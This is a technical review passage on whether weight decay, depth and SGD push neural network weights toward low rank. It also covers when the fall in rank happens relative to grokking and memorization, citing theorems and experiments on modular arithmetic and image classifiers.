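Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, derive a limit on rank for non-linear networks too. It rests on the rank of a single update. Suppose a layer multiplies its input u by W, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. For one training example, the gradient with respect to W is

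$$\nabla_W \ell = \delta u^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank at most 1 for any label and any differentiable loss. A batch of B examples therefore gives a gradient of rank at most B. (A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many patches of an image, so each example can contribute as many directions as there are patches.)

With learning rate μ and penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights, each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ and adds a new update. After n steps,

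$$W_T=(1-2\mu\lambda)^n\,W_{T-n}+U_n, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(U_n)\le nB .$$

The weights from n steps ago fade exponentially, while the recent updates span at most nB directions. Suppose the size of the weights has settled, in the sense that the ratio of their norms from one step to the next approaches 1. Galanti and colleagues then show that late in training, W lies within a fraction ε of its norm from a matrix of rank at most

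$$\frac{B\,\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2\mu\lambda}.$$

This argument doesn't depend on the labels, so the same limit applies to a network that learns a rule and one that memorizes random labels, as long as both use the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay.

The limit is useful only if it is lower than the largest rank the matrix's dimensions allow. Galanti and colleagues tested it on a network with layers 10,000 neurons wide. The table compares their settings with those of the transformer that Mehendale and Chopra trained to add modulo 97, using a tolerance of ε = 0.3. The last row is a hypothetical case in which the transformer has the same weight decay but trains on one example at a time.

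| Network | Batch size B | Shrinkage per step, 2μλ | Limit on rank | Largest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide image classifier | 6 | 0.0016 | 7,114 | 10,000 |
| Modular-addition transformer | 2,822 | 0.001 | 5.4 million | 128 |
| The same, one example at a time | 1 | 0.001 | 1,897 | 128 |

The theorem barely constrains the rank of the wide classifier, since tightening the tolerance to 0.1 raises the limit to 11,234, above the width of the layer. It gives no useful limit for the transformer, because a single gradient over the full training set can already have full rank. Even with batches of one example, the weights of a matrix with 128 rows would have to shrink by about 1.5 percent per step, roughly 15 times the actual rate, for the limit to fall below 128. The transformer also used AdamW, which rescales every entry of the gradient separately, so an update from one example need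 not have rank 1. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the low rank of networks that grok with full batches.

Its qualitative predictions were more accurate. Galanti and colleagues trained image classifiers, including the convolutional network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay lowered the count, but batch size made little difference without weight decay.

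Among ResNet-18 models that fitted all their training images, those trained with smaller batches had lower rank and higher test accuracy. Batch size also affects much else about training, so this comparison cannot show that lower rank caused the higher accuracy. In the published version, *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) call the effect on test performance "noticeable, yet marginal".

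### Low rank with full batches or without weight decay

Another argument works for batches of any size, but only once training has reached a stationary point. There, weight decay and the gradient of the data loss cancel, so W is proportional to the sum of δu^⊤ over all training examples. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the examples form K groups at some layer, with identical features and labels within each group, then every later weight matrix has rank at most K, because all examples in a group contribute the same δu^⊤. If the examples in each group are similar but not identical, the distance from a rank-K matrix is at most a constant times the variation within the groups, divided by the strength of weight decay. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* also derives a low-rank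 bias at stationary points.

This result requires the network to have grouped its training examples, which it can do without learning a rule that works on new ones. If a network trained on random labels maps the images of each class close together (neural collapse), its later layers must be close to rank 10 when there are ten classes. For addition modulo 113, the same reasoning allows a rank of 113. This barely restricts a matrix with 128 rows, and it is far more than the ten directions that five key frequencies take up.

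Low-rank updates can also occur without weight decay. In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs on synthetic data with 32 input dimensions and 4 classes. With smooth activations, most of the change in the first layer occurred in a fixed set of 8 dimensions, twice the number of outputs. Their theorem for two-layer networks bounds the change outside those dimensions at each step. It assumes a small, evenly scaled starting matrix, input data with equal variance in every direction, a fixed second layer and squared-error loss, but it doesn't assume that the labels follow a rule.

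The theorem also requires the number of outputs to be less than half the number of inputs. An MLP that adds modulo 97 just misses this condition, with 97 outputs and 194 inputs, and twice its number of outputs would include every input direction anyway. The theorem also covers only changes to the weights, so it doesn't establish whether the trained matrix, which still contains the starting weights, has low rank.

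### Two examples that keep rank high and many layers that lower it

Training may not find a low-rank solution even when one exists. *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks* (Timor, Vardi and Shamir, 2023) proves this for a ReLU network with two hidden neurons trained on two examples. The proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on squared error without weight decay.

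The two inputs have length 1 and are more than 90 but less than 180 degrees apart. The two target vectors also have length 1 and are linearly independent. A first layer of rank 1 can fit these examples if its two neurons point in exactly opposite directions and each responds to a different input. Gradient flow from small starting weights doesn't reach this solution. Once a neuron responds to only one example, every further update moves it along that example's input vector. The neurons end up pointing close to the two inputs, which are not opposite each other, so if the network reaches zero error, its first layer has rank 2.

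The layer need not even be close to rank 1. Timor and colleagues show that its two rows stay well apart in direction and similar in length, with a probability that depends on the angle between the inputs. Of their 288 simulations, 79 reached negligible error, and all 79 had weight matrices with stable ranks clearly above 1.

They reach the opposite conclusion for very deep networks that fit the data with the smallest possible weights. Suppose that some network with k layers fits every example, and none of its layers has a Frobenius norm above B. Among all networks with k′ layers that are at least as wide and fit the same data, take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. If k′ is larger than k, then

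$$\frac{1}{k'}\sum_{l=1}^{k'}\frac{\sigma_1(W_l)}{\|W_l\|_F}\;\ge\; B^{-k/k'} .$$

Each ratio on the left is 1 divided by the square root of a layer's stable rank. As k′ grows, the right-hand side approaches 1, and the average can be 1 only if every layer has rank 1. For a small network with k = 2 and B = 100, the right-hand side is 0.40 for 10 layers and 0.91 for 100. A ratio of 0.91 corresponds to a stable rank of 1.2.

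The theorem requires a single output, non-negative targets, and at least one input of length at most 1 whose target is at least 1. Random labels on distinct inputs can meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues' construction gives a two-layer network that fits them if each input includes a constant to replace the bias terms. Labels that are harder to fit may require larger weights and so a higher B, but adding enough layers compensates for any fixed B.

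The average can hide a few layers of high rank. A network of 100 layers could look up its stored answer in the first two and pass that single number through the other 98 at rank 1. Its average ratio would be at least 0.98, even though the first two layers did all the memorization.

For two-class classification, the corresponding theorem gives a weaker limit of about 0.71, which is equivalent to a stable rank of 2. It covers the networks with the smallest weights among those that classify every example correctly by a fixed margin. Random labels can also satisfy its conditions. Neither theorem shows that training finds the network with the smallest weights. Weight decay favours small weights but may leave the network at another solution. For two-class problems, Timor and colleagues cite a proof that gradient flow approaches a first-order stationary point of the margin problem, but only that.

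### Low rank at the expense of margin

Depth can favour low rank even when a low-rank solution separates the classes less well. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses a deep linear classifier trained without weight decay, in which the features of each example are free parameters. The model has no real inputs and the labels only assign examples to classes, so the model is the same whether the labels follow a rule or are random.

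The full-rank solution for ten classes spreads them over nine directions, with the largest possible angles between them. A rank-2 solution places them at equal intervals around a circle. The two can be compared by multiplying five matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of 1 and equal nonzero singular values. At rank 9, each nonzero singular value is 1/3, and the product has a norm of 1/81. At rank 2, each is 1/√2, and the product has a norm of 1/4. For the same size of weights, the rank-2 solution therefore produces outputs about 20 times as large.

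The rank-2 solution's classes are much closer together relative to the size of its outputs. When both solutions' outputs are scaled to norm 1, the correct class's output exceeds the next highest by 0.333 in the full-rank solution and by 0.027 in the rank-2 solution, about 12 times less. But the rank-2 solution's outputs are 20 times larger, so its margin is 64 percent larger for the same weight norm. With four matrices instead of five, its margin would be 23 percent smaller than the full-rank solution's. Garrod and colleagues prove that with as few as three matrices and six classes, some lower-rank solution beats the full-rank one.

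Training can also push the network towards low rank from the start. In a simplified version of the model with a special starting point, a small singular value a of the output matrix grows at a rate close to a^{2L/(L+1)}, where L + 1 is the number of matrices. With four matrices the exponent is 1.5, so a singular value four times as large as another grows eight times as fast. Width counteracts this, because the singular values of a very wide network with random starting weights begin to grow almost equally. The full-rank solution also remains a local optimum, which helps explain why it is common in practice.

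Garrod and colleagues found the same effect of depth when they added several ReLU layers to an image classifier. Adding more layers lowered the effective rank of the classifier's average outputs for each class, while wider layers generally raised it. Across 45 models trained on handwritten digits, lower effective rank generally went with worse test performance, the opposite of what we would expect if low rank indicated a good solution.

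### What rank can guarantee about test error

Low rank can guarantee generalization if it makes the whole network simple enough. Suppose b bits are enough to write down any network under consideration, and the n training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the test examples. A standard counting argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

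Rank affects b because a matrix with m rows, n′ columns and rank r has only r(m + n′ − r) free numbers. If b is small enough, a network that fits its training data cannot be a lookup solution. A network that fit random labels would violate the bound, because its test error would be close to that of guessing.

Mehendale and Chopra's transformer is far from meeting this condition. With 2,822 training pairs, the bound drops below 100 percent only if b is less than about 8,100 bits. A rank-8 embedding table for 97 numbers with 128 entries each has 1,736 free parameters. At 8 bits each, these alone take 13,888 bits. Low effective rank would not be enough by itself either, because the bound applies to the network with each matrix replaced by its low-rank or rounded version, and that network must still fit the training data.

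Other bounds use stable rank and can tolerate a tail of weak directions. Apart from factors for the size of the network and its inputs, the main term under their square root is

$$\frac{\prod_l \sigma_1(W_l)^2}{\gamma^2\,n}\;\sum_l \text{stable rank}(W_l),$$

where γ is the margin on the training examples. Low stable rank tightens such a bound only if the margin doesn't shrink too much relative to the weights. In the example with ten classes and five matrices, going from nine directions to two lowers the stable rank of every layer by a factor of 4.5. The margin, measured against the product of the largest singular values, falls by a factor of 26. The term under the square root becomes about 150 times larger, so the solution with the lower rank has the weaker guarantee.

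## When rank falls during grokking

The theorems don't establish whether rank falls because a network generalizes or simply because training continues. Researchers who track rank during training on modular arithmetic all find some matrix whose rank falls, but some report the drop when test accuracy jumps, and others report it about 900 or 18,000 steps later.

### Four conditions on one task

Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, largely following Nanda and colleagues' design, and tracked the singular values of its weight matrices. They varied the weight decay and the share of input pairs used for training.

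| Pairs used for training | Weight decay | Generalization | Rank of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | None | None during the run | Stays high |
| 30 percent | 1.0 | Sudden, after memorization | Falls as the network groks |
| 70 percent | None | Gradual | Falls |
| 90 percent | None | Yes | Low from early in training |

They report that the sudden drop in the loss on unseen pairs in the run that grokked "coincides precisely" with the onset of low rank. In the run with 90 percent of the pairs, the transformer reached a low-rank solution without weight decay. Many of its singular values were above 1, so its weights were not especially small, and its generalization did not depend on a small weight norm.

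The four runs support a link between low rank and generalization in this transformer, but they don't isolate it. The two runs with 30 percent of the pairs differ in weight decay, which can lower rank by itself. The runs without weight decay differ in how much data they used. None of the four networks generalized at high rank, although MLPs that add modulo 97 can.

Yunis and colleagues also compared the singular directions of the embedding table with those of the first attention matrix. The two sets began to align early in training, and the final low-rank solution gradually emerged from directions whose singular values ranked in the middle. A solution can therefore be forming in a matrix before its directions have the largest singular values.

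Features can lose rank during grokking too. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which discusses the same transformer runs, cites Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024), who saw feature rank fall as deep MLPs grokked. The 2026 paper also suggests that grokking happens because the network first memorizes, and weight decay then pushes it towards low rank and so towards generalization. If so, rank should start to fall before test accuracy rises, or at the latest at the same time.

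### Transformers lose rank around the onset

Mehendale and Chopra dated the fall more closely by saving their transformers every 250 steps. They mainly measured the matrix that feeds the MLP block. All 29 transformers that grokked had memorized their training pairs by step 250, but they began to grok at different times, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. If memorization triggered the fall in rank, rank would fall at about the same step in every run.

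Instead, the fall in rank came later in runs where the onset came later. Rank also falls early in training as the random starting weights decay, so Mehendale and Chopra looked for a second fall after step 4,000. This fall was steepest an average of 905 steps after the onset, with a standard deviation of 506 steps. Across runs, when the onset was 1,000 steps later, the steepest fall was about 1,020 steps later. They defined this measure on 15 seeds and then trained 15 more to check it. The average lag was 964 steps in the first group and 850 in the second.

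The second fall began on average 1,888 steps before the onset. Test accuracy was already rising by then. It had passed 10 percent in 28 of the 29 runs and averaged 34 percent, though it varied widely between runs. About 37 percent of the second fall came before the onset and the rest after it.

Comparing runs at the same step rules out training time as the explanation for the fall in rank. Twenty transformers had passed their onset by step 12,500, and nine had not. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many singular directions it takes to reach 99 percent of the sum of the squared singular values. At that step, the count averaged 32 in the runs that had passed their onset and 72 in those that had not, although all used the same weight decay. It was 86 in a run that never grokked.

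The circle mechanism was partly in place before the rank fell. Mehendale and Chopra tracked it with two losses from Nanda and colleagues. One keeps only the key frequencies in the network's outputs, so it drops as the mechanism forms. It had completed half its drop 1,966 steps before the onset, about when the second fall in rank began. The other removes the key frequencies and rises as the network loses its stored answers. It had completed half its rise 1,026 steps before the onset, while rank was falling. This order suggests that much of the fall in rank comes from removing the lookup solution, and less from building the rule.

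### MLPs can generalize first and lose rank much later

In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, the effective rank of the first layer had not yet fallen when the networks began to generalize, at step 12,633 on average. Compression, which they date to the first step at which effective rank drops 1 percent below its highest value so far, started an average of 6,367 steps later. About 99 percent of the decrease came after generalization began. Compression also started after generalization began in all 30 MLPs trained on multiplication modulo 97 or addition modulo 113.

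The late fall in rank depends on the optimizer. AdamW divides each gradient by an estimate of its recent size plus a tiny constant, here 10⁻⁸. Late in training, nearly all of these estimates were smaller than the constant, so the division no longer evened out the sizes of the updates. AdamW then behaved like gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 100,000. The remaining gradient mainly increased the weights along their existing direction, and the largest singular values grew while the smaller ones hardly changed.

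Mehendale and Chopra tested this by continuing three MLPs from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with other optimizers. The effective rank averaged 115.1 at first. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1,000 raised it to 117.8, while gradient descent with momentum and an effective learning rate of 100,000 lowered it to 103.8. Test accuracy stayed at 100 percent in every case. The same generalizing network can therefore gain or lose rank depending on how training continues, and the late fall in rank doesn't show that the network is still learning the rule.

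Weight decay doesn't drive the fall in these MLPs either. The average onset was step 12,700 without weight decay and step 13,400 with it set to 0.1. But effective rank later fell by 14.9 percent without weight decay and by only 0.5 percent with it, the opposite of what we would expect if weight decay caused the fall.

### The rank at the onset can be far from its final value

Truong asked whether the effective rank of the embedding table at the onset is a good estimate of its final value. The main experiments train MLPs with a learned embedding table on addition and multiplication modulo 59. To vary how fast they grok, Truong held the total weight norm at a fixed multiple of the norm that unrestricted training reaches at grokking. Each run lasted 200,000 steps.

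In the MLPs that compressed, the effective rank at the onset of generalization was usually three to five times its final value, with a median of 3.3. The rounded figures for individual settings range more widely, from about 2.5 to 7 times. The rank at the onset can be a misleading guide to the final rank, as two neighbouring settings for addition show. With the norm held at 1.05 times the reference value, the effective rank fell from 48 at the onset to near 12 at the end. With the norm held at 1.00 times the reference value, it fell only from 46 to about 42.

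The network whose rank stayed at 42 reached about 99 percent test accuracy but never 100. Truong treats it as a boundary case and leaves it out when comparing the timing of the other settings, which is reasonable for measuring how long compression takes. But the network still answered nearly all unseen sums correctly without a low-rank embedding table, which is evidence against treating low rank as a requirement for generalization.

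Effective rank fell between the onset and the end even with ordinary weight decay, so fixing the norm did not create the drop. The median went from 37 to 18 for addition and from 23 to 3 for parity, the task of determining whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Participation ratio and stable rank also fell after the onset, though stable rank fell less.

In one-layer transformers trained on addition, the gap was smaller. At the onset, the effective rank was typically 1.34 times its final value for the embedding table and 1.48 times for the output matrix. Only 16 of the 21 transformers with a fixed norm reached 90 percent test accuracy, and some took more than 100,000 steps, so these ratios come from few runs.

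The rank a network reaches at grokking may be temporary. In some MLPs with weak weight decay, the embedding table had an effective rank of about 22 when the network grokked, and it stayed there for a while. Much later, the weight norm roughly doubled and the rank dropped to about 4. The late drop in rank in Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs also came with growing weights, so the two drops may have the same cause, but Truong did not test different optimizers.

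### LayerNorm and the share of compression before the onset

Truong also measured how much of the total fall in the embedding table's rank had happened by the onset. If r₀ is the effective rank before training, r_g the rank at the onset and r_f the final rank, the share is

$$\frac{r_0-r_g}{r_0-r_f}.$$

This share was 0.87 for a transformer without normalization and 0.66 for an MLP. Adding LayerNorm, which rescales a network's activations to a common mean and spread, lowered the transformer's share to 0.25. If a table starts at rank 50 and ends at rank 10, a share of 0.87 means its rank is about 15 when the network begins to generalize, while a share of 0.25 means its rank is still 40.

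The comparison changes only LayerNorm, but it uses few seeds and runs of at most 60,000 steps. The share also includes the early fall from erasing the random starting weights. A network that groks sooner has had less time to lose those weights, so a lower share doesn't necessarily mean the final compression started later. Separating the early fall from the final compression would require measuring the share from after the initial decay, as Mehendale and Chopra do.

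One possible explanation is that LayerNorm makes a network insensitive to the scale of its inputs, so it can answer correctly before its embedding table compresses. Truong planned a test of this in advance, with a simpler normalization that removes only the scale of each embedding vector. The share stayed at 0.90, about the same as without normalization, which ruled the explanation out. It is still unknown which other part of LayerNorm delays compression.

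### Bracket depth and SCAN

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, studied two tasks outside arithmetic. In the Dyck task, a transformer trained on only 50 sequences of brackets has to give the nesting depth at each position. In SCAN, a larger transformer trained on 2,048 examples translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Both models were trained with a weight decay of 1.0.

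Xu measured the spectral gap, the difference between the two largest singular values, in the matrices that compute the attention queries and keys. In the Dyck runs, the query matrix's gap started at about 0.03 and eventually reached as much as 1.89. The three networks grokked between steps 600 and 1,400, when the gap was still small, and it kept growing long afterwards. The SCAN networks grokked between steps 2,500 and 4,000 and ended with gaps between 0.19 and 0.62.

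A spectral gap depends on only two singular values and changes when the whole matrix is rescaled, so it doesn't measure rank. But at the end of one Dyck run, the effective rank was almost certainly low. By step 20,000, the largest singular value was about 1.24 and the next was below 0.001. Even if all 127 others were just below 0.001, the effective rank would be only about 2.1. For SCAN, we can't tell from the gap alone how low the rank became.

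These runs are consistent with Truong's finding that rank can keep falling after a network generalizes, but they don't show that generalization caused the fall. Xu's comparison runs had no weight decay, kept small gaps and never grokked, and Xu attributes the growing gap in the other runs to continued weight decay. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the largest singular value separated from the others before grokking, so the order varies with the task.

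### An embedding table that kept its rank

AlquBoj and colleagues tracked the rank of an embedding table, the layer after it, and the product of the two in an MLP. The embedding table kept its rank, while the other two lost rank. The rank of the layer after the embedding fell early, while the training loss was falling, then levelled off and fell again as the network grokked.

The starting weights may partly explain why the table's rank held steady. AlquBoj and colleagues note that their embedding table typically starts with much larger singular values than the first layer. Their weight decay settings, 0.001 and 0.005, were also far weaker than the 1.0 common in transformer experiments, so the table's initial random values could have faded slowly and kept its rank high. The product can still lose rank because the next layer can ignore most of the directions in the table. AlquBoj and colleagues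 did not test this explanation directly.

They also tried a version of their optimizer that gave the embedding table a learning rate ten times as high. All three training setups lowered the rank of the product, but only this one kept changing the rank after the network had generalized. They conclude that rank alone does not capture the onset of grokking.

### Why the dates disagree

Most of the differences in timing come from how each study defines the fall in rank. The table gives average lags for Mehendale and Chopra's networks, which add modulo 97, and median lags for Truong's, which add modulo 59.

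| Network and matrix | Event | Steps relative to the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer mod 97, input to the MLP block | Second fall begins | 1,888 before |
| Transformer mod 97, input to the MLP block | Second fall is steepest | 905 after |
| MLP mod 97, first layer | Rank drops 1 percent below its peak | 6,367 after |
| MLP mod 97, first layer | Fall is steepest | 9,667 after |
| MLP mod 59, embedding table | Fall is 90 percent complete | 18,000 after |
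| Transformer mod 59, embedding table | Fall is 90 percent complete | 27,000 after |

Truong measures the lag as the number of steps after the onset that rank takes to complete 90 percent of its remaining fall. Suppose rank approaches its final value exponentially from the onset, with the remaining distance shrinking by a factor of e every τ steps. The fall is then steepest at the onset, but it takes 2.3τ steps to be 90 percent complete and 3.0τ to be 95 percent complete. Researchers looking at the same curve could therefore say that compression coincides with grokking or that it lags far behind, depending on whether they time the steepest part of the fall or its near completion. In Truong's data, raising the required share from 80 to 95 percent more than doubled the lag, from 0.65 to 1.46 times the number of steps to the onset.

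Truong sets out to correct Yunis and colleagues, but much of their dispute also comes from timing different events. Yunis and colleagues compare the drop in loss with the start of low-rank behaviour, while Truong dates when compression is nearly finished. A lag of 905 steps is also hard to see in a plot of a whole run, because it is less than 4 percent of a 25,000-step axis.

The length of a run limits how long a lag it can show. Mehendale and Chopra stopped their transformers at step 25,000, so none of them could have shown a lag of 27,000 steps. A transformer whose onset came at step 21,000 had only 4,000 steps left to compress.

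Within a single network, the share of the fall in effective rank that comes after the onset depends on the matrix. Counting from the first training step, Mehendale and Chopra found that this share was 22 percent for the embedding table, 31 percent for the input to the MLP block, and 62 percent for the attention value matrix. Their figure for the embedding table is fairly close to the 13 percent that Truong's share of 0.87 implies for a similar transformer, so the two studies largely agree when the same matrix is measured in the same way.

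The choice of measure can also change when rank appears to fall. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, the stable rank of the first layer peaked around the onset and began to fall thousands of steps before the effective rank did. When a few large singular values grow, stable rank falls at once, but effective rank changes more slowly because it depends on the entropy of the whole spectrum. Truong's squared version of effective rank is also more sensitive to the largest singular values.

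By comparison, the accuracy threshold makes little difference when a network groks quickly. Average test accuracy in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers rose from 82 to 97 percent in the last 500 steps before the onset, so using a threshold of 90 percent instead of 95 would move the onset by less than 500 steps. The threshold matters more when accuracy is unstable. In one of Xu's Dyck runs with a high learning rate, accuracy first crossed 98 percent at step 900 but didn't stay above that level for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900.

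The logging interval limits how precise these dates can be. Mehendale and Chopra checked their method on artificial curves with a point every 250 steps. The method dated a gradual fall correctly but dated an abrupt one 500 steps too early. Dating a fall too early would shorten the measured lag after the onset, so this kind of error can't have produced the lag.

All of these studies of weight matrices are available as preprints, and no published, peer-reviewed replication has checked their timing of the fall in rank. Mehendale and Chopra's runs with extra seeds are a useful safeguard, but the same team did them with the same code. Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi's work on features is also a preprint.

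### What the order of events shows about cause

A fall in rank can't cause a rise in accuracy that came before it. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, almost all of the fall came after test accuracy began to rise, so it doesn't explain why they generalized. The same applies to any compression that Truong and Xu measured after their networks had reached high test accuracy.

In the transformers, test accuracy nearly always began to rise before the second fall in rank, so this fall didn't start the rise. But accuracy still had to climb from about 34 to 95 percent, and falling rank could have contributed to that. Alternatively, removing the stored answers may have both raised accuracy and lowered rank, without either causing the other.

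A steady effective rank also doesn't prove that nothing relevant has changed. A few directions can begin to encode the rule while many random ones still account for most of the effective rank, so the relevant change may come before effective rank responds to it. Yunis and colleagues' transformer suggests this can happen, since its solution emerged from the middle of the ranking.

Statistical tests of whether accuracy or effective rank changes first don't settle whether falling rank causes grokking. Mehendale and Chopra used Granger tests, which check whether the past of one series improves predictions of a second series beyond what the second's own past allows. Changes in accuracy helped predict changes in effective rank in all 15 MLPs, while changes in effective rank helped predict changes in accuracy in at most six. As they point out, accuracy stays flat at 100 percent for most of training,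 so the results mostly reflect the fact that accuracy changed first. Testing for cause requires changing the rank directly, and when Mehendale and Chopra capped it from the start of training, their transformers did not reliably grok sooner.

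## Rank in networks that memorize without generalizing

Low rank is evidence of a rule only if networks that memorize under the same conditions keep a higher rank. Researchers can obtain memorizing networks by shuffling the labels, or by keeping the true labels and using runs that fit the training data but haven't generalized when training stops. Shuffling guarantees that a network that fits the labels has memorized them, but it makes the data harder to fit. A run that hasn't generalized is trained on the same task as one that has, but its network may already have learned part of the rule and might generalize with more training.

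### Image classifiers trained on random labels

Yunis and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with completely random ones. Both versions reached zero training error. The middle layers ended with a much higher effective rank under random labels. Yunis and colleagues show this in plots averaged over three seeds but don't state the size of the difference.

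Both versions used the same training settings: SGD with momentum, a constant learning rate of 0.001, no weight decay, and 300 passes through the data. Zhang and colleagues had lowered the learning rate to zero during training, and their random-label networks fitted the data only late. Yunis and colleagues kept the rate constant so that the schedule would not affect the two versions differently. Neither weight decay nor the number of steps can therefore explain the gap. The two versions may still differ in how long they trained after fitting their labels, because a network that fits sooner spends more of its 300 passes with little left to learn.

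Without weight decay, nothing erases the random starting weights, so a middle layer that training barely changed would also have a high effective rank, even if the network stored its answers in other layers. Yunis and colleagues' measurements of alignment suggest that the middle layers did change. The output directions of one layer came to match the input directions of the next and stayed that way when the network was trained on true labels, but with random labels this alignment appeared and then vanished with further training.

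### Non-negative rank under partly random labels

*Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk, 2018) measured features instead of weights and varied the share of random labels. Because ReLU activations are never negative, the paper used the non-negative rank, which counts the fewest non-negative patterns that add up to them. The non-negative rank of a matrix A is the smallest k for which A = UV, where U has k columns, V has k rows and neither contains a negative number.

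The non-negative rank is never lower than the ordinary rank, but it can be higher. For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first and last rows add up to the same vector as the middle two, so the ordinary rank is 3. Writing the matrix as a sum of three rank-one terms requires subtraction, which a non-negative factorization doesn't allow. Each term in a non-negative factorization can only fill a rectangular block of nonzero entries. No such block contains more than two of the matrix's eight ones, so the non-negative rank is 4.

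If every image in a batch activates the same neurons, a ReLU layer is linear on that batch. The non-negative rank tends to be higher when the patterns of active neurons vary more. Collins and colleagues expected images of one class to activate similar neurons in the deep layers of a network that generalizes. A network trained on random labels has to group unrelated images, so its patterns should vary more.

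Computing the exact non-negative rank is infeasible for large matrices, so Collins and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with an approximation of non-negative rank at most k, passed it through the rest of the network and recorded the accuracy as k increased. They tested 60 convolutional networks with 11 layers, ten at each of six levels of label randomization, using batches of 50 images, each from a single class. All 60 networks fitted their training labels perfectly.

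In the deep layers, networks trained on more random labels lost more accuracy at the same k, so their activations had a higher non-negative rank. The early layers behaved similarly in networks trained on true or partly random labels. In the last convolutional layer, images with the same label were close together at every level of randomization. Networks trained on fully random labels went through the same stages in earlier layers, which made them outliers in a layer-by-layer comparison. A researcher who measured only one layer could therefore misjudge how much a network had memorized.

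Collins and colleagues also compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which limits the ordinary rank. This separated the levels of randomization less well, because a few components were enough for good accuracy even in networks that had memorized a lot. Ordinary rank was therefore the weaker sign for features. One limitation of the test is that accuracy also depends on the margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. A network with small margins may lose accuracy under compression even if its features have the same rank as those of a network with larger margins.

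The method also worked on networks trained without artificial labels. Across 96 CIFAR-10 classifiers with different batch sizes, weight decay and optimizers, generalization error correlated more closely with how well a network tolerated non-negative compression than with how well it tolerated principal component analysis or the random silencing of neurons.

### Weight decay lowers rank in memorizing transformers too

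In Mehendale and Chopra's experiments, seven transformers learned their training sums modulo 97 by step 250 but did not grok within 25,000 steps. One used a weight decay of 1.0, the same as the runs that grokked, while three used 0.3 and three used 0.1. Their final test accuracy was between 2 and 13 percent, compared with 1 percent for guessing.

Weight decay complicates rank measurements in these networks because it shrinks the random starting weights, which spread over all directions. Suppose that a matrix has 128 singular directions and starts with a singular value of 1 in each, and that training adds 1 to 60 of them to store answers. The effective rank is then about 121. If the starting values shrink to 0.02 and the learned part stays the same, the effective rank falls to about 67, even though the network has learned no general rule and still stores its answers in the same 60 directions.

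In the real transformers, this fading alone reduced the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the MLP block to about 60 percent of its initial value, whether or not the network grokked, so Mehendale and Chopra counted only the fall after step 4,000. From then to the end of training, effective rank fell by an average of 60 percent in the 29 transformers that grokked and by 15 to 23 percent in the seven that didn't. At its steepest, the fall was 10.4 units per 1,000 steps in those that grokked and between 2.1 and 4.6 in those that didn't.

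By the end of training, the memorizing run with a weight decay of 1.0 had lost about half of its initial effective rank, while the runs that grokked had lost about three quarters. Seen alone, the memorizing run would look like a clear case of compression.

At step 4,000, about 30 percent of the starting weights remained with a weight decay of 0.3 and 67 percent with 0.1, compared with 2 percent with 1.0. The 22 to 23 percent fall after that step in the runs at 0.1 therefore includes further fading of the starting weights. The fall was only 15 percent in the run with the same weight decay as the grokking networks.

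At step 5,000, when all the transformers were memorizing and none had generalized, those trained with more weight decay had lower effective rank. With a weight decay of 1.0, it took an average of 73.5 directions to reach 99 percent of the sum of the squared singular values in the runs that later grokked, and 75 in the one that never did. The count was 92 with a weight decay of 0.3 and 113 with 0.1.

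By the end of training, the count had dropped to an average of 18 in the runs that grokked but was still 68 in the matched memorizing run. The gap is large, but it is based on only one control with the same weight decay, and that control may have been about to grok. Its count had fallen from 86 at step 12,500 to 68, and its test accuracy had reached 8 percent. If it was switching to the rule, a network that went on memorizing would probably have kept a higher count, and the true gap would be larger.

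### The gap varies between matrices

By the same count, the contrast between grokked and memorizing networks is very different in other parts of the transformer. The table shows Mehendale and Chopra's figures at the end of training, and its column for grokked networks gives averages over 14 runs.

| Matrix | Largest possible | Grokked | Memorizing, weight decay 1.0 | Memorizing, weight decay 0.1 or 0.3 |
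|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 97 | 30.4 | 42 | 34–44 |
| Attention queries | 32 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Attention keys | 32 | 4.0 | 4 | 4–19 |
| Attention values | 32 | 24.3 | 30 | 30–31 |
| Attention output | 128 | 21.3 | 42 | 43–52 |
| Input to the MLP block | 128 | 18.1 | 68 | 73–84 |
| Output of the MLP block | 128 | 11.8 | 62 | 61–79 |
| Output layer | 98 | 23.8 | 62 | 62–73 |

Rank clearly distinguishes memorizing networks from grokked ones in the matrices around the MLP block, but does so poorly in the embedding table, even though the table contains the circles that the rule requires. In one memorizing run, the embedding table needed 34 directions, within one standard deviation of the average for grokked runs. Part of the reason is the table's tail of weak directions, which accounts for most of the 30 directions in grokked networks.

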